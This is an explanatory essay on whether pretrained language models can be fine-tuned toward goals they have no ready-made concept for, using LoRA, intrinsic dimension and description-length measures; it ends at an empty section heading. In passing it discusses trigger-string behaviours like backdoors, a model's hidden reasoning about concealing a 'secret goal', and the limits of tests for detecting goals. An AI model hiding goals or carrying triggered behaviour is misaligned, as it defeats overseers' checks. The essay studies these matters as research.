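# How hard it is to instill goals for which a pretrained model has no ready-made concept

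## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a vast body of text, nearly all of it written by people. In fine-tuning, developers train it on much less material to behave in a particular way, for instance as an assistant that answers questions. Pretraining leaves the model with internal representations of many things people write about, such as honesty, tax law and seasickness. Fine-tuning seems to work largely by making some of these representations more active and others less so. It is less clear what happens when a developer wants a goal for which the pretrained model has no ready-made concept, meaning no representation that it can already use in many contexts. Such a goal might take far more data or trainable parameters to instill, and some goals might be impractical to instill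 at all.

Suppose a developer has one pretrained model and three possible targets for it. The first, general caution, is for the model to prefer the safer option whenever it has a choice. The second, triggered caution, is for it to do so only when the input contains a meaningless string, such as "vq7 lorrim 03", and otherwise behave as before. The third is for it to raise some quantity that no human text describes. An example is hard to give because any description of the quantity would itself be human text, but one can picture a chemical plant with a thousand sensors and a pattern across their readings that no engineer has had a reason to pick out.

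Models are already familiar with the goal of making paperclips, because a machine that fills the world with them is a stock figure in writing about AI, so that goal would not serve as the example. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a case in which the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 opened with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's fine-tuning encouraged that goal, and they attribute it to stories about paperclip-making machines.

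Instilling the goal should get harder from general caution to the undescribed quantity. For general caution, the training examples only have to pick out one of the many concepts the model already represents. Triggered caution also requires a detector for the string, and pretraining doesn't help the model guess the string because it is arbitrary. The string is short, though, since five tokens (the word-pieces in which models process text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 amount to about 83 bits of information. For the sensor pattern, training would have to build a representation of the quantity and then attach behavior to it. How much training the first step takes depends on whether the model already represents the parts.

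*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of reasoning exact by measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the pretrained model's help. But a goal with a short description may still be hard to train, because training adjusts weights step by step in whatever direction lowers the error and may miss a solution that a programmer could write in one line. The expected ordering is therefore a hypothesis that only experiments can settle.

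### Pretraining and the two kinds of fine-tuning

During pretraining, an algorithm shows the model the beginning of a document and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. Marks and colleagues point out that to predict the rest of a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", a model needs some version of the multiplication procedure, and to predict the rest of a story about two rivals for a job, it has to model what each of them wants. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes today's leading models as having more than a trillion parameters and being trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

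Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and training raises the probability of every token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same small model on three-digit addition with each method, using the same 2,000 prompts. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model produced eight answers to each prompt, and each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 77 percent of new problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to between 93.5 and 96 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 94 percent.

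The two methods did equally well here because the model could already add correctly most of the time. They provide very different information, though, since an example answer shows the model what to write, while a score only rates what the model wrote on its own.

### Adapters and rank

Fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model, but often a developer changes very few. The usual cheap method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which the paper *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, the weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and replaces it in use by

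W + (a/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts, a is a fixed scale, and r is the rank. If W takes in lists of length d_in and puts out lists of length d_out, then A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out. The adapter for this matrix thus has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters.

Full fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix has 8,192, and a rank-16 adapter has 131,072, which is under 1 percent of the full count.

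Rank is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each combining one column of B with one row of A. Each piece measures how strongly the input points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. A rank-1 adapter can make only one such change to a given matrix. A higher-rank adapter can make several at once, and according to *LoRA*, an adapter with the same rank as the original matrix is roughly as expressive as full fine-tuning.

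Even a rank-1 adapter has many adjustable parameters, because it normally modifies many matrices in every layer. Thinking Machines Lab counts 3 million trainable parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, and Tan and colleagues put a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 40 million. These are only about 0.04 and 0.6 percent of the models' sizes, but even 3 million parameters leave plenty of room for a complicated change. A low rank therefore shows that a behavior takes few parameters relative to the model's size, not that the behavior is simple.

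### What it means for a model to have a concept

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Having* a concept can then mean two things, both of which can be tested. The first is read-out, where the position of the activations along the direction shows whether the concept is present in the text. The second is steering, where adding the direction to the activations while the model writes brings out the corresponding behavior, and subtracting it suppresses the behavior. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) discusses theoretical work that connects the two tests, called the linear representation hypothesis, and adds that the hypothesis does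 not necessarily hold for every concept, layer or model.

Researchers have found many such directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing a single direction made chat models refuse harmful requests less often and left their general abilities intact. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. A concept may also need more than one direction. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026).

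In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) adjusted a model's caution without changing its parameters. They had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. From these choices they estimated how attractive the model found each gamble, then fitted a direction in its activations that predicted the attractiveness. When they gave the model new choices, such as an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against $3,000 for certain, adding the direction pushed it toward the gamble and subtracting it pushed it toward the safe option. For this model, then, "be more cautious" is close to an instruction to adjust something it already represents.

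Zhu and colleagues also tried a more obvious way to find a direction that would change the model's choices. They subtracted the average activations for words about safety from those for words about risk, but the resulting direction had little effect.

A direction can also pass the read-out test but fail to steer the model. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a distinction from behavioral economics between gains and losses that exist only on paper and those a person has cashed in. People take different risks after paper gains and losses than after cashed-in ones. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction in the smaller model Gemma 3 4B that separated the two cases, including in prompts not used to compute it. They then added the direction at several strengths, and also subtracted it, while the model chose how much to bet.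 The median change in the bets was zero at every strength.

Their result covers one layer of one small model, and after the word-based recipe failed, we should hesitate to conclude that no better direction exists. It still shows why read-out alone is weak evidence. A model may carry information about something without using it in the decision at hand, so a concept counts as ready-made for a goal only if it passes both tests.

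Having a concept is also different from having a goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) observes that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, so even a paperclip maximizer must represent paperclips. But a model can represent paperclips without ever trying to make any. Carlsmith grants this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* but argues that concepts present from early in training are more likely to end up structuring a system's motivations. To instill a goal, a trainer must link a concept to action, and must also teach the concept if the model doesn't already have it.

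### Cost and reach

Two claims about unnatural goals are often made together, but they need separate evidence. The **resource claim** is that goals far from anything the model represents need more data or more trainable parameters than natural ones. The **reach claim** is that ordinary training will not instill some goals at all. Even if the resource claim is true, training may still be able to instill every goal with enough data or parameters. And a goal could be out of reach even though a modestly sized adapter could encode it, because training fails to find the right parameters.

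Tan and colleagues' experiment includes a clear example of such an obstacle. They planted a few random eight-digit identifiers among ordinary training records, and the model could learn these only from the training data. After each identifier had appeared sixteen times, supervised fine-tuning had stored an average of 23.8 of its 26.4 bits. Reinforcement learning with the same adapter stored nothing. Over those sixteen appearances, the model made 384 attempts at each identifier when there were about 90 million possibilities, so it never guessed the right one and never earned a reward for it. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a model that starts out getting no reward learns nothing from this kind of training. A random number is not a goal, so the comparison is limited, but it shows that whether training can reach a target depends on the method as well as the target.

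Some statements of the reach claim are much stronger. Anthropic has written that it would not know how to train an AI assistant that is not human-like. Carlsmith draws a parallel from biology, arguing that natural selection could not point human motivation directly at "inclusive genetic fitness" because humans had no such concept until recently.

However, Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random parameters learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, without any human games to imitate. Neural networks can therefore acquire goal-directed behavior without learning from human text. The reach claim is plausible only for pretrained models and for the amounts of fine-tuning that developers actually use, which are growing.

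Both claims matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. If goals without a ready-made concept are harder to instill, training is unlikely to produce an inhuman goal by accident, and bad behavior should mostly take forms that people recognize, such as ambition or resentment. Developers would also have to work harder to instill good traits that human writing seldom depicts, such as comfort with being turned off or modified, an example Marks and colleagues mention. If current methods cannot instill such goals at all, that would count against the fear, which Carlsmith attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that these methods will fill AI systems with a tangle of alien drives. But developers then could not instill some goals they have good reason to want, and training aimed at such a goal may settle on the nearest human concept instead.

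## Measuring how natural a training target is for a given model

The claim that unnatural goals are harder to instill is circular if "unnatural" only means "hard to instill". Testing it requires a measure of how natural a target is for a particular model that is separate from how hard the target is to instill. The three main candidates are the length of the shortest program that does the task using the model, the number of bits needed to transmit the right answers while a model learns to predict them, and the probability the model assigns to the target before any fine-tuning. Some researchers also use quantities from the training run itself, such as the loss at a given size of weight change or the direction of the first training step, but these are closer to measures of the difficulty that naturalness is supposed to explain.

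### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that grades each answer. For school arithmetic, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the scoring function gives 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A program's score is its average grade over inputs drawn from the distribution.

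The complexity of task T at score d, written C(T, d), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least d. This program must contain everything it needs. Conditional task complexity, C(T, d | M), is the same length when the program may also read the weights of a model M for free. The difference

I(T, d; M) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | M)

is the information that the model contains about the task at that score. A program that solved 90 percent of school word problems from nothing would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a good language model to call on, it might be little more than an instruction. In these terms, a natural target is one for which C(T, d | M) is small.

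Nobody can compute these lengths in general. A search that tries every program in order of length, stopping at the first one that scores high enough, may get stuck on a program that runs forever, because no general procedure can tell which programs do. But any program that scores high enough gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds. A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and answers the questions. It uses the model itself to compress the examples, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space. An adapter program stores the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, usually at 16 bits per parameter. A prompt program leaves the weights unchanged and stores a compressed prompt, such as a few worked examples, which it places before each question. A program's length includes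 the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries.

They tried these on three pretrained models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo3 with 7 and 32 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. By comparison, Olmo3-7B's pretraining text came to about 24 terabytes.

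The best results mostly came from prompts among the shortest programs, from stored data among mid-length ones, and from adapters among the longest. Counting the examples needed and counting the parameters needed are therefore two ways of bounding the same quantity.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they found got Olmo3-7B above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, while with pretrained weights the best reached 67.6 percent. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score, and 25 million to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "use only lowercase". After post-training, the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved either score. Pretraining made high scores reachable, and post-training greatly shortened the programs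 needed to reach them. Some of that shortening may be due to the post-training data, which included training material for both tests.

A target's naturalness therefore depends on the model and on its stage of training. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, found the same dependence with a related measure. They trained LoRA adapters, compressed each one, and recorded the smallest file that kept 90 percent of the improvement on new examples. When they used the same three datasets on seven pretrained models, the file sizes differed substantially between models, and so did the datasets' ranking by file size.

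### The cost of transmitting the answers

Finding short programs requires a search, but a second measure can be computed directly from a training run. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same list of inputs. Only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same model, and it assigns probability p to the correct label, she can send that label in −log2 p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, and one with probability close to 1 takes almost none.

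Bob also needs the model, and there are two ways to account for that. In a variational code, Alice sends the model's weights first and spends few bits on weights whose exact values hardly matter. In an online code, she sends no weights at all. The two agree on a starting model and a training procedure, Alice sends a first batch of labels, and both train on it, which leaves them with identical improved models. She uses the new model to encode the next batch, and so on. Sending one label at a time, the total is

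L = Σ −log2 p_(i−1)(correct label i | input i)

where p_(i−1) is the model after training on the first i−1 examples. If the labels follow a pattern that training picks up quickly, most of them cost very little.

Voita and Titov used both codes to compare a natural target with an arbitrary one. They trained small classifiers to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random label, so "table" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Using ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings, the classifiers were 97.5 percent accurate on the real labels and 91.9 percent on the random ones. The variational codelengths were much further apart, at 85,000 bits for the real labels and 470,000 for the random ones. With the word embeddings alone, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3 percent against 93.7),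 but their codelength was still longer (267,000 bits against 163,000).

The online code gave similar figures for the first layer, 96,000 and 515,000 bits. The variational code is longer when the classifier is larger, and the online code is longer when the classifier learns slowly from examples. The agreement between them therefore suggests that, in this experiment, a target that needed more data also needed a larger classifier, which gives some support to the resource claim. However, the evidence comes only from small classifiers reading a frozen model.

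The online code also brings back the circularity problem. Its length is the sum of the losses along the learning curve, so saying that targets with long online codes need more data nearly repeats the definition. The length is more informative when it predicts something else, such as how large an adapter must be.

Part of the online code's length comes from whatever remains unpredictable after training. Subtracting the length of the same data encoded with the final model isolates what the model has learned, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this difference to estimate the length of the model's own description. A simple predictor is then one that training finds from few examples, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this link to description length by proving that a quantity of this kind is an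 upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to fine-tuning. They take the length of the online code for n training examples and subtract n times the final model's average loss on new examples. The result should be small when fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has and large when it has to teach one. It also depends on the training algorithm, so targets should be compared only with the algorithm held fixed.

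### The probability before training

The simplest measure is the probability p that the pretrained model gives to the target answer when shown an input, or equivalently −log2 p bits. Because this is measured before any fine-tuning, it cannot just be another measure of how much training the target needs.

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) show that the less probable a keyword is in a text before a model is trained on that text, the more the keyword spills over into unrelated contexts afterward. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords, and trained models on one text at a time. After training on a text that associated the feeling of joy with the color vermilion, for example, a model also suggested vermilion as the color of polluted water, sand and human skin.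 There was very little spillover when the keyword's probability had been above about 1 in 1,000. The pattern held for three families of models. However, it concerns side effects, and a target could have large side effects and still be easy to train.

### A trigger and a random table in bits

Program length allows a rough comparison of targets by hand, because picking one of N equally likely items takes log2 N bits. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 3 × log2(100,000), or about 50 bits. A table that gives a random eight-character string for each of 40,000 inputs, with 36 possible symbols (letters and digits) in each position, takes 40,000 × 8 × log2(36), or about 1.65 million bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts random labels in the same way and notes that a structured task, such as arithmetic, may have a much shorter description than a list of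 its answers.

The other rows below use made-up but plausible numbers for general caution and for the chemical plant with a thousand sensors.

| Target | What the program must specify | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| General caution | One concept out of a million equally likely ones | 20 |
| Three-token trigger | Three tokens, each out of 100,000 | 50 |
| Sum of ten sensor readings | Which 10 of the 1,000 sensors to add up | 78 |
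| Weighted sum of all the sensors | An 8-bit weight for each of 1,000 sensors | 8,000 |
| Random table | 40,000 strings of eight characters | 1,650,000 |

The trigger and the table are equally arbitrary, but the table is about 33,000 times as long. It is also longer than the 151-kilobyte program that brought Olmo3-32B close to its best score on word problems. The trigger adds little to the program length of the behavior it switches on, provided the model already has that behavior. So program length given the model measures how much a target adds to what the model already contains, and a target can look very odd to a person without adding much.

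Likewise, a quantity computed from the sensors can have a short description even if nobody has described it before, as long as the model can already read the numbers and add them up. But the 78 bits are only enough to specify the goal. A program that *raises* the quantity must also work out which valves to turn, and if the model cannot already do that, the instructions for doing so will make up most of the program's length.

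### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the target is to end every answer with the word "vermilion", and the pretrained model gives that ending a probability of one in a million. Under the model's initial probabilities, encoding the ending takes about 20 bits per answer, or about 20,000 bits for a thousand answers. But the program is short, because a one-line instruction is enough. The online code should also be short, because the model would learn the habit after a few examples, and the remaining endings would then take almost no bits to encode.

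Initial probability can also make a target look too easy. If the labels are coin flips, a model that gives each side a probability of 1/2 gives no single label a low probability, but a table of 1.65 million flips is as long as the table of random strings. Initial probability makes random text look too hard, because pretrained models are fitted to real text. Tan and colleagues measured that these models give random sequences even lower probabilities than a plain table would.

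Codelength and program length differ most for patterns that are simple but hidden. A standard cryptographic generator can produce all 40,000 strings from one short seed, so the program needs only the generator and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits. But the strings look random to any practical learner, so the online code would still take about 1.65 million bits.

Excess description length and program length differ even for truly random labels. Donoway and colleagues show that excess description length is about zero for such labels, however thoroughly the model memorizes its training examples, because memorizing them does not help with new ones. Program length counts the 1.65 million bits the model must store to reproduce the table. Excess description length counts only learning that helps predict fresh labels, and no program can predict random labels better than guessing.

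### How far to trust the measures

All the measured program lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the whole model. But the GSM8K training examples compress to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored them and repeated the training should do about as well. David and colleagues' file sizes also depend on the compression method. At about one bit per stored number, two methods that distorted an adapter's weights to a similar degree kept 3 percent and 86 percent of its improvement.

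A short program therefore shows that a target is natural for a model, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is unnatural. Random tables are the exception, because a counting argument gives a lower bound on program length. Fewer than one in a thousand possible tables can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few short programs. This is true even when the programs may consult a model, provided the table was drawn independently of the model. No such argument is available for a meaningful goal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also did not measure C(T, d) without a model, so the information a model contains about a task has been defined but not measured.

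For short programs, fixed overhead hides the differences in length. The script that runs a model with a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program for word problems uses a prompt, most of its length is this script. Changing the programming language can also shift every length by some constant. Experiments of this kind can distinguish a kilobyte from a megabyte, but they would not detect the 50-bit difference between caution and triggered caution.

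The measurement also depends on the scoring function. Reaching a higher score requires a longer program, and Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance keeps improving as a power law with more fine-tuning examples, so a task has no single complexity. With noisy labels, the plain online codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) therefore proposes choosing a target loss and counting only the bits above it.

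A score can easily miss rare conditions. If a trigger appears in one input out of 10,000, a program that ignores it can still score 99.99 percent. Donoway and colleagues note that their measure has the same problem, since a rule that saves b bits on a fraction f of inputs contributes only about f × b bits per example. Measuring how much complexity a trigger adds therefore requires scoring the triggered inputs separately. For goals in particular, a score measures only behavior on the test inputs, so it cannot distinguish a model that has the goal from one that acts the same way on those inputs for another reason.

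Even an exact program length would not show how hard a target is to train. The definition sets no limit on running time, so a short program that searched every possible line of play would count as a perfect chess player, although nobody could run it to the end. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also may not find a short solution that runs fast, even when one exists. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* with parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. They set a network's weights by hand so that it solved the task exactly, even for strings longer than those in the training data. By their measure, these weights took about 870 bits to describe. They then trained the same kind of network from random weights with an objective that rewarded short descriptions. The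 trained network got every training example right, but its description took 2.8 million bits, and it was correct on only 60 percent of the longer strings.

Those networks started from random weights, and a pretrained model may start closer to a short solution. What a developer can do with a bound therefore depends on the kind of program behind it. Data and adapter programs either contain the result of a training run or rerun one, so when one of them is short, gradient descent has already found the solution. A short prompt, or a description worked out by hand like the 78 bits for the sensors, does not guarantee that gradient descent can find it.

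## How few parameters ordinary tasks need

The size of a trained adapter puts an upper bound on how much a task adds to what a model already contains, so researchers have looked for the smallest adapter that can still be trained. For ordinary tasks, the number of trainable parameters has fallen from a few hundred in 2020 to 13 in 2026. Whether an unnatural goal would need more parameters is a separate question, and the answer depends on what these counts measure.

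### Training in a random subspace

The method comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. A network with D parameters is a point in a space of D dimensions, and ordinary training can move that point in any direction. Li and colleagues allowed it to move only within a small random slice of the space:

θ = θ_0 + Pv

Here θ_0 is the list of D starting weights, v is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. The experimenter draws P once and freezes it, then sets v to zero so that the network starts at θ_0. Training adjusts only v, and each entry of v shifts all D weights in its own fixed random pattern. The experimenter repeats this with larger values of d until the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of full training. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension.

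A toy problem shows what intrinsic dimension measures. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, and the task is to make the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 dimensions of freedom. A random slice almost surely contains a solution if it has ten dimensions, but almost surely doesn't if it has nine. When Li and colleagues trained in random slices, they first found solutions at ten dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that solutions are plentiful enough for a low-dimensional random slice to hit one. This is a stronger property than having a short description, since a task could have a simple but very rare solution.

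A network of 199,210 parameters that classified handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750. Across twenty such networks, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, although the largest network had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest. The intrinsic dimension was 4 for balancing a pole, 700 for making a simulated humanoid walk, and 6,000 for playing the video game Pong from the screen image.

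Li and colleagues also tried two arbitrary changes to the digits task. When they gave each training image a random label, the intrinsic dimension rose from 750 to 190,000. They had to measure this on the training images, because nothing learned from random labels carries over to new images. In the other experiment, they kept the true labels but scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. A network with no built-in assumptions about the layout of an image still needed 750 parameters. A convolutional network, which is built on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, needed 1,400 instead of 290. The scrambled task was as orderly as the original, but it violated that assumption. Pretraining also gives a model assumptions, so an orderly but unfamiliar goal might need several times as many parameters as a familiar one, though still far fewer than random content.

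The exact figures should be treated with some caution because they depend on how they are measured. Li and colleagues chose the 90 percent threshold because the dimension needed to match full training varied widely and sometimes came close to D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value also depends on the training algorithm. In its experiments, keeping only a network's largest weights and retraining them often worked well with fewer parameters than a random slice needed.

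### Starting from a pretrained model

Those networks started from random weights. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) used the same formula with the weights of a pretrained language model as θ_0. On MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large (2019) reached 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance with 207 trainable parameters. On QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions and about a hundred times as many training examples, it needed 774. BERT-Base, which is smaller and older, needed 1,608 for MRPC and 8,030 for QQP.

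Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks at regular intervals. The intrinsic dimension kept falling throughout pretraining, although pretraining never used the six tasks. They also compared many existing models on MRPC and found that larger ones generally needed fewer trainable parameters. Those models also differed in their pretraining methods, so size may not be the only cause. They interpreted the trainable parameters as a description of the task in the terms the pretrained model provides. The parameters therefore give an early estimate of what Vergara-Browne and colleagues later defined as conditional task complexity.

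The 90 percent threshold is less demanding than it sounds. If full fine-tuning gets 85 percent of the answers right, the small version has to get 76.5 percent. On a task with two possible answers, random guessing gets 50 percent, so the small version needs only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over chance.

### When a small adapter matches full fine-tuning

Unlike with random slices, training a LoRA adapter chooses the directions as well as the amounts. Thinking Machines Lab tested how small these adapters can be at the scale developers use. It trained adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and compared them with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate in every case. The supervised experiments used one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning. The reinforcement learning experiments used math problems and rewarded correct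 answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at the same pace. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving, but more slowly, so adapters with too few parameters needed more training. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, even though they had about as many parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion).

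In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by counting the information in a reward. The update after each answer is the weight change that would make the answer more likely, multiplied by how much better the answer scored than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The weight change can be computed without knowing the reward, so only the relative score carries information about what the reward favors, and for right-or-wrong scoring that is at most about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters to store them. In supervised fine-tuning, each token can supply roughly one bit. Ten thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each would come to about 10 million bits if the model had to memorize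 them, although learning the general pattern takes less.

This estimate does not depend on the goal being rewarded, because a right-or-wrong score for a bizarre goal would also supply at most one bit per answer. The success of rank-1 adapters in reinforcement learning is therefore partly due to how little information the method supplies, and not only to the naturalness of math.

### Thirteen parameters

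Standard LoRA cannot go below rank 1. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got past this limit with a method called TinyLoRA, which combines adapters with random projection. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture the few directions in which W acts most strongly (two in the main experiments). Each P_i is a fixed random matrix, which is 2×2 in those experiments. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u. Many matrices in the model can share the same v, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

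Morris and colleagues used this to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

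Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as word choice, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn those too. In reinforcement learning, details that don't affect the score tend to cancel out over many attempts. But supervising every token doesn't have to require many parameters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), a student model with a small adapter wrote its own answers while a stronger teacher model supplied a training signal for every token. On math, this earned about 10 percent more reward than training such small adapters directly with reinforcement learning. The extra parameters may therefore be needed for imitating text that the model didn't write.

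The 13 parameters may not have taught the model much. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already had the necessary knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. Before training, the model scored 76 percent on GSM8K in their first experiment, but 88.2 percent in another group's evaluation, which they use as the baseline for a second experiment. In that second experiment, training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the score to 91.8 percent, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 15 in the first. Since the model's score depends this much on the test conditions, part of its gain may come from learning to answer in the way the test requires.

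Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, followed this up in October 2026 with 2,098 training runs on ten models. For the same instruction-tuned Qwen model, they found little to gain at any adapter size. Even ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, whereas Morris and colleagues report a gain of 10 points from 13 parameters. The two groups used different baselines and limits on answer length. Qwen models without instruction tuning had more to gain:

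| Trainable parameters | Qwen2.5-7B: gain on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 256 | 16.9 points | 21.7 points |
| 81 million (rank-32 LoRA) | 28.5 points | 30.4 points |

So four parameters gave about a quarter of the gain from 81 million, and 256 gave well over half.

Other model families improved much less. With four parameters or fewer, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues likewise found that Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The most likely reason is that Qwen's developers included pretraining data that improves its math, although the families also differ in architecture. If so, the same task is more natural for one model than for another of the same size, which the resource claim would lead us to expect.

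A poor result with few parameters can also mean that the training method missed better settings. Kulkarni and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which tries parameter settings, scores each on a batch of problems, and uses a statistical model of the scores to choose the next setting. With two parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning and 7.1 from Bayesian optimization. Both methods used the same random tables, so reinforcement learning could have reached the better settings but did not find them.

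TinyLoRA also works outside math. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained Qwen3.5-4B on math, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each subject, they trained a teacher with a rank-64 adapter, then transferred its skill to a student with 3,984 trainable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The finished adapters took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most about a kilobyte, and kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's performance. On database queries, accuracy rose from 4 to 64 percent, though some of that may come from learning a strict answer format. In these experiments, finding a good solution took a much larger adapter than storing it did. So if a developer fails to instill a goal by training a small adapter, the goal may still fit in one.

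### The rank needed for an arbitrary network

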